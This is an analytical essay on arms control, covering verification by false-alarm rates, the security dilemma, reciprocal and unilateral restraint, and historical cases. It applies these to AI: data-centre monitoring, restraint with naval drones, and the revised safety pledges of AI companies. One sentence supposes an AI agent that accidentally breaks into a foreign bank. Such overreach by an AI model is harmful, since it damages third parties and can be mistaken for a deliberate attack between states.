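Suppose inspectors monitor 1,000 data centres, 5% of which are cheating, with a detector that flags 90% of the cheating sites and 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 45 of the 50 cheating sites and about 47 of the 950 honest ones. About half of the alarms would be false, so a government that treated every alarm as proof would accuse the owners of about 47 honest sites.

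Suppose inspectors then visit every flagged site and err as often as the detector, but for unrelated reasons. They confirm about 40 of the cheats and wrongly accuse only two honest sites, so about 95% of their accusations are correct. But ten cheats now escape instead of five, and 47 honest owners have to let inspectors in. The visits help only if the inspectors don't repeat the detector's mistakes. A second power meter would misread the same rhythm as the first, but an inspector who examined the program might identify it correctly.

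As with nuclear warning, false alarms are a bigger problem when real cases are rare. If only one of the 1,000 sites is cheating, about 50 of 51 alarms are false. If an agreement allows seven visits and inspectors choose at random among the sites that raised alarms, they have about a 12% chance of catching the cheating site. With three visits, the chance is about 5%. Both are below the 20% chance that B needed to deter A from skipping the boat trials.

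In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union argued over how many on-site inspections a nuclear test ban should allow. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted seven inspections a year, while Khrushchev had offered three. Daley describes both figures as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

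Even the day-long power test, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, would produce about 110 false alarms a year if inspectors applied it daily to 300 honest data centres. A government should therefore settle the number and kind of follow-up visits before it signs an agreement. Daley also warns that opponents of an agreement can present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that verification is impossible. He proposes that experts from both sides test the methods together before negotiating positions become fixed.

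### What a state can monitor without permission

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) separates methods that need little or no access to the suspected state from those that need its approval. The difference matters most when relations are bad, because a state can withdraw its approval.

| Evidence | What it can show | Whose help it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Data centres above about 10 megawatts | Nobody's |
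| Spies and defectors | Almost anything, but unpredictably | Only the people who talk |
| Chip production and sales records | Who bought the chips | Chipmakers and their governments |
| Electricity records | Hidden sites with a large, steady demand | The other state's power companies |
| Visits to data centres | How many chips are there | The other state |
| Power meters at data centres | Whether the chips are training a model | The other state |
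| Chip records and cable taps | What the chips have run | The other state, and sometimes chipmakers |

Russia stopped American inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty six months later, although both countries said they would keep to its limits. The United States could still watch Russian missile bases by satellite, but satellites can't show how many warheads a missile carries. An AI agreement that relied on visits would have the same weakness, because if the visits stopped, each side could still see the other's largest data centres but not what their chips were doing.

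Better technology won't necessarily make inspections more acceptable. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that states can use the same information to check an agreement and to gain a military advantage. Records that prove a laboratory kept to a training limit might also reveal when it ran its experiments, and a rival could store those records and analyse them later with stronger AI. Daley therefore wants the inspected state to be able to check what inspectors collect, keep and pass on.

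### Promises that need little checking

Some promises are useful without inspections because neither side gains much by breaking them. This is mostly true of agreements between navies to use set signals and to give notice before exercises. A nuclear state whose submarines can survive an attack also gains little by breaking a promise to keep humans in control of its nuclear weapons, so that promise is useful even though nobody can verify it.

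A promise to report AI incidents is less reliable. A government may want to hide an embarrassing accident in one of its laboratories, especially if no other country will notice. It has more reason to report an AI agent that has accidentally broken into a foreign bank, because that bank's government will probably find out and may mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack.

Governments can also misjudge how tempting it is for a rival to cheat. A weapon that seems useless to one state may seem valuable to another, as biological weapons did to the Soviet Union. A government therefore needs to know how valuable its rival thinks a weapon is before accepting a promise without verification.

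## When one state's restraint works without an agreement

A state can also hold back without a promise from its rival. Neither side then has to negotiate inspections, which helps when relations are bad. But the rival can take advantage, so the state needs some reason to expect its restraint to do good.

A state may benefit from its own restraint whatever others do, as is probably true of the American directive on autonomous weapons and most declarations on human control of nuclear weapons. Its restraint may also lead a rival that was arming out of fear to show restraint too. Or it may start a norm that other states adopt later, even if the main rival does not. *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (Péczeli, 2024) describes the American declaration on military AI of February 2023 as such a norm. The United States chose a set of practices for itself and hoped others would adopt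 them.

James Morrow studied violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. According to Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, he found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare". But governments make most decisions about which weapons to build in peacetime, when they have more time and less to lose.

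### The security dilemma

Many steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade. Two states that both want peace can therefore end up arming against each other.

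Officials sometimes overlook the possibility that both states will hold back. In 1903, a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it favoured building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the case in which neither country built.

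Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, but one that could not has to arm at the first ambiguous sign of danger. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait until an aggressor had shown its aims because it was an island, while Austria had strong neighbours on several sides and had to act sooner. Jervis's argument implies that restraint is safest for a state with secure defences, and that a state can make its rival more willing to hold back by making the rival less vulnerable.

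Restraint also works better when a rival can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Forts can't be used to invade, so a state that relies on them should frighten its neighbours less than one that buys tanks. But forts can also mislead. Hitler built them in the west to keep France out while he expanded in the east. British leaders in the 1930s knew that an insecure state can look aggressive, and this time they mistook an aggressor for an insecure state.

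### Restraint that a rival can match

The economist Thomas Schelling thought that rivals could limit their weapons without signing anything. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 1960), he suggested that one side might hold back only as long as the other did something comparable. He believed the United States and the Soviet Union already did this in small ways. For instance, their bombers seemed to stay behind certain lines on patrol, although as far as he knew nobody had spelled the lines out.

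Two states can hold back without trusting each other, because each expects that if it stops holding back, the other will too. But both must recognise the same limit without discussing it. Schelling therefore expected a halt to all nuclear tests to last longer than a halt only to tests of certain sizes at certain heights, since each side might choose different sizes and heights.

Schelling developed these ideas with Morton Halperin in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). According to Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019), they argued that arms control and military strategy should have much the same aims, such as avoiding a war that neither side wants. Arms control could mean fewer weapons or more, and it could include unilateral steps as well as treaties.

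An accident can end an unwritten limit. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler then ordered the Blitz.

The psychologist Charles Osgood wanted states to be more patient than Schelling did. In a 1962 book he proposed a strategy called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. Under his rules, reproduced in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a state announces each step in advance, explains that it is part of a policy of reducing tension, and invites the other side to respond in some way. It varies the steps, so that some might concern trade or science instead of weapons. The Belfer Center adds that each step should be small and reversible enough not to endanger the state that takes it.

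Schelling's kind of restraint ends when the rival fails to match it. Under GRIT, a state keeps going for a considerable time without a response, because a suspicious rival may dismiss the first few steps as a trick. If the rival responds, the next step can be larger. According to Russia Matters, if the rival makes a warlike move, the state answers firmly enough to show that it isn't weak, but not so strongly that it ends the process.

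President Kennedy's actions in 1963 looked much like GRIT. In June he announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Five days later, Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers, and within ten days the two countries had agreed to install a hotline. They signed a treaty against atmospheric tests in August.

Kennedy probably wasn't following Osgood's plan. The Belfer Center says he knew the book, but McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later said that he hadn't heard of GRIT himself at the time, and that Kennedy had no further steps in mind. The Cuban missile crisis had also frightened both leaders eight months earlier, so they may have been unusually ready to respond. The exchange of steps had slowed by autumn. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni blamed this partly on its success, because the Soviet Union had begun to offer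 its own steps, which the United States would have had to match just before an election year.

### How large a step has to be

A rival may hold back only to win trust and exploit it later. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) argues that a state can prove its good intentions with a costly signal, a step that a peaceful state would take but an aggressive one would avoid because of what it would have to give up.

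Yoder and Haynes (2020) set out a simple version of his model in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. Two states each choose whether to hold back or arm, see what the other did, and then choose again when more is at stake. If both arm, each gets 0. A state that holds back alone gets −1. A peaceful state gets 2 if both hold back and 1 if it arms alone, while an aggressive state gets 1 if both hold back and 2 if it arms alone. The model multiplies first-round payoffs by a number that represents the size of the first step.

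Suppose each state thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is peaceful. A peaceful state will hold back in the second round only if it puts that chance at 50% or more, so the other state's behavior in the first round has to raise its estimate. The table shows what each kind of state can expect over both rounds if its rival takes restraint in the first round as proof of peaceful aims.

| Size of the first step | Peaceful state holds back | Peaceful state arms | Aggressive state holds back | Aggressive state arms |
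|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.2** | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| **0.5** | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| **1** | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

If the first step of restraint is small, an aggressive state gains by taking it to appear peaceful, so restraint doesn't show that a state is peaceful. If the first step is as large as the second, even a peaceful state won't risk it. If it is half as large as the second, only a peaceful state gains by taking it, so its rival can trust that it is peaceful.

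With 20% trust, any first step between 0.4 and about 0.67 works. With 10% trust, it has to be between 0.2 and 0.25. So distrustful states have to start with smaller steps and have much less room to misjudge the size.

Offensive realists think a state can hardly ever reassure a rival in practice, because any step big enough to convince the rival would be too dangerous to take. Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments. As Kydd predicted, peaceful players recognised each other best when the first round was medium-sized. But they cooperated less often than the model predicts, and low trust at the start made cooperation considerably harder, which Kydd had not expected. A president has more to lose than a laboratory player and might be even more cautious, but also has years and an intelligence service to study the rival.

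### Biological weapons, 1969

Tucker and Mahan (2009) write in *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* that the United States and the Soviet Union both had advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive programme. The United States destroyed its stockpile and kept only defensive research.

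The United States gave up little that it needed when it gave up biological weapons. Germs act slowly and depend on the weather, and the country could use its nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The physicist Bernard Feld had noted in *Inspection Techniques* (1960) that biological weapons might be more useful to a small country because they are cheap. A superpower therefore had its own reason to discourage everyone from using them.

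The decision helped start a norm against biological weapons. Governments signed the treaty banning them in 1972, and it came into force in 1975. But the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its secret weapons programme at the end of 1971, and the programme went on to violate the treaty. In 1979, an accident at a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax and killed at least 66 people.

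The renunciation was a weak signal in Kydd's sense, because the United States gave up so little by making it. It was also hard to observe, since a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons. The United States may even have undermined the signal. According to the historian Raymond Garthoff, an American double agent falsely told the Soviet Union that secret work on the weapons was continuing. That may have encouraged the Soviet expansion, but it doesn't excuse the Soviet Union's decision to break the treaty for years afterwards.

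Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons could not make Soviet laboratories safe, but it was still a good one. It saved the United States money, avoided accidents in American weapons laboratories and helped to make the weapons disreputable, and the country could still retaliate against an attack.

### Nuclear tests, 1958–1961

In March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, having just finished a series of tests. The United States and Britain stopped their own tests at the end of October, while the three countries negotiated a ban. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in early November and then stopped. None of the three tested again for almost three years.

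They gave up the chance to improve their designs, which mattered more to them than germ weapons did. Schelling, writing during the halt, considered it arms control without a formal agreement. He thought each side held back partly because it expected the other to resume testing if it did. Neither side could inspect the other, but both could detect large explosions, so only small or well-hidden tests might have escaped notice.

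At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower said that the United States no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium on nuclear tests, but would give notice before testing. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 with only a day or two of warning. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the most powerful ever conducted. It must have prepared for months, but its rivals did not recognise the preparations in time.

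The Soviet Union's decision gave it a head start, but not a decisive one, because the United States resumed underground testing within two weeks. Schelling's theory fits both the halt and its end fairly well. His condition that each side watch the other was only half met, since the two governments could see tests but not the preparations for them.

Mikhail Gorbachev tried a halt to nuclear testing again in August 1985, but the United States kept testing because it wanted to develop new weapons and check old ones. Gorbachev extended the halt several times, as Osgood might have advised, and gave up after about 18 months. The halt was still useful, because he let American scientists install seismometers near the main Soviet test site, which showed that the two countries could monitor each other's tests at close range.

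UNIDIR (2026) studied this halt alongside the decisions of 1969 and 1991. It argues that unilateral steps are quicker and more flexible than treaties and may help rebuild trust. It also admits that three American and Soviet cases are a narrow basis for general conclusions.

### Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He called on the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an answer. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Bush added further cuts on 28 January 1992, and Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, responded the next day.

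The United States made some of the changes visible at once. Koch (2012), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, describes how crews taxied their bombers away from the alert areas at 11 bases on 28 September. That evening, for the first time in over 30 years, no American bomber was on alert. The Soviet Union could see the empty alert areas by satellite, but neither side could count the other's artillery shells. Corin, in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, stresses that the promises were not legally binding and that nobody could verify them.

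The American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, which Koch calls the largest cut in so short a time. The initiatives account for much of that fall, though the United States would probably have retired some of the weapons anyway. American officials later said that Russia had not done everything it had promised, but without inspections they could not confirm this.

Bush gave up weapons that had lost most of their purpose. The Soviet army was leaving eastern Europe, so NATO no longer needed nuclear shells to stop Soviet tanks, and both countries kept enough long-range weapons to deter an attack. Both governments also feared that the Soviet Union would lose control of the thousands of small warheads scattered across its republics, since a coup against Gorbachev had failed in August and the country was falling apart. Gorbachev may have welcomed an excuse to bring the warheads under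 control, so his quick reply doesn't prove that a more confident rival would have done the same.

### Anti-satellite missile tests, 2022

On 18 April 2022, the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground, the sea or the air. Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites in November 2021, creating more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. The crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to take shelter.

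The pledge covers tests, not the missiles themselves or their use in war. The United States had already shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite, and it can practise by aiming at an empty point in space. Other countries would notice a violation quickly, because radars would pick up the debris.

By the end of 2023, another 36 countries had made the same pledge. In December 2022, the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the pledge, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. But none of the 36 had destroyed a satellite in this way, so they gave up almost nothing. Of the three other countries that had done so, Russia and China voted against the resolution and India abstained.

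No country carried out such a test in the two years after the pledge. This is weak evidence that the norm works, because states rarely test anyway. China tested in 2007, the United States in 2008, India in 2019 and Russia in 2021. The norm's effect will be clearer if one of them has a strong reason to test and decides against it.

### When restraint succeeds

Six conditions help to explain the different results.

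| | Biological weapons, 1969 | Nuclear tests, 1958 | Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Anti-satellite tests, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Military value of what the state gave up** | Low | Considerable | Low by then | Low |
| **Substitute** | Nuclear weapons | Designs already tested | Long-range nuclear weapons | Tests without a target |
| **Lead or secure deterrent** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
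| **Could rivals see compliance?** | Hardly | Yes for large tests | Yes for bombers, not for stored warheads | Yes |
| **Could the state reverse it?** | Slowly | Quickly | Partly | Quickly |
| **Did the rival fear the harm?** | Too little to stop | Yes, though it also wanted to test | Yes | Partly, since debris threatens its satellites too |
| **Result** | A treaty, but secret Soviet expansion | A halt of almost three years | Matching cuts within days | Many followers, but not the main rivals |

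Low military value, a substitute and a secure deterrent make restraint safe for the state that tries it, but they don't make its rival follow. The United States had all three in 1969 and in 1991, and the Soviet Union responded in kind only in 1991. Whether a rival follows seems to depend more on its own fear of the harm.

Giving up something of low value also proves little about a state's intentions. To reassure a rival, a government has to give up something it values or accept some risk, as Kydd's model shows. But a government that only wants to stop harming itself or to start a norm can begin with weapons it hardly needs, such as blinding lasers.

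A state that can quickly reverse its restraint has less to fear from cheating, but its rival also has less reason to rely on that restraint. Péczeli similarly argues that informal commitments are fast and flexible, but that a government can drop them when circumstances change, and other countries have fewer legal means to punish one that does.

### Two choices about AI

A navy could announce that its armed, self-steering boats will keep at least two kilometres from other countries' crewed warships in peacetime, except in its own waters. This rule meets the six conditions well. The boats can still patrol, and crewed ships can go closer when necessary. A country with a strong navy loses little if a rival doesn't adopt the same rule. The rival can measure the distance by radar without examining any software, and the navy can withdraw the rule within a day. The rival also has reason to welcome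 the rule, because a malfunctioning boat could endanger its sailors.

The rule would work much like the lines that Schelling thought patrolling bombers observed. A rival could exploit it by steering a warship towards the boats to drive them out of a disputed area. The navy could respond by sending a crewed ship to take the boats' place and telling the rival that repeated abuse would end the rule.

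A country that stopped training more capable AI models would be in a very different position. Governments think such models could bring great military and economic power, and older models are only a temporary substitute. The country would soon lose a lead of a few months, and a rival could not confirm by satellite that the training had stopped. The country could resume training at any time, but it would not recover the lost months.

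A rival that feared losing control of its own AI might still stop too, but a government could hardly count on that in advance. A full halt is also more like the largest first step in Kydd's model than the medium one. Delaying one model by a few weeks to test it and publishing the results would be enough of a sacrifice to show some seriousness without giving up the lead. The government would benefit from the tests even if its rival ignored them.

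### When companies hold back

Companies have tried similar restraint, though their rivals are other companies rather than states. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract. That June, it published principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, or for surveillance that violates international norms.

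Google could afford this because military contracts were a tiny part of its business. But within months the heads of Amazon and Microsoft said their companies would keep working with the US military, and Palantir took on much of the work on Maven. The pledge kept Google's employees out of the project but did not stop it, because the Pentagon had substitutes for Google.

Google removed both promises in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, two senior executives, cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead AI development. Human Rights Watch replied that the change showed why voluntary principles can't replace enforceable law. The executives' argument may justify some military work, but it doesn't explain why Google needed to drop every specific limit on weapons.

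Anthropic's pledge concerned its main product and was therefore much more expensive to keep. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required stricter safeguards as its models became more capable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't introduce adequate safeguards in time. Anthropic replaced this policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the new policy dropped the pledge to pause, and quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

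Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change. One is that the company had hoped governments and other companies would act once a model crossed a danger threshold, but its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that it was high. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time the studies ended.

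The company also found that governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. It doubted that one company could meet the strictest requirements. It cited the research organisation RAND, which reported that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic still counts part of the old policy as a success. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require companies to publish such plans. The policy helped to start a norm, much as the anti-satellite pledge did. The duty to write and publish a plan spread furthest, and it burdens a company far less than a pause would.

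The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company also publishes nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks. Outside experts must review those reports in some circumstances. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

Many critics concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi reports that some now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless, and he asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. He thinks the claim that competition caused the change is too simple but not wrong.

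The critics have the better case on the original promise. Anthropic says it recognised from the start that some later safeguards might be impossible for one company, so it should have made the pledge conditional then. People who relied on the pledge, including some employees and customers, had reason to think it was meant precisely for times of competition. But the company is probably right that a pause by one developer would not have made the others safer, because its competitors could have carried on, as Palantir did after Google left Maven.

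A company could instead promise to pause if named competitors do, and say what evidence it would accept that they had paused. With this kind of reciprocal restraint, the company would give up little until the others agreed. Anthropic's promise in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators, whatever other companies do, is also easier to keep than the old pledge. Evaluators may find faults that the company wants to fix anyway, and outsiders would soon notice if it shut the evaluators out.
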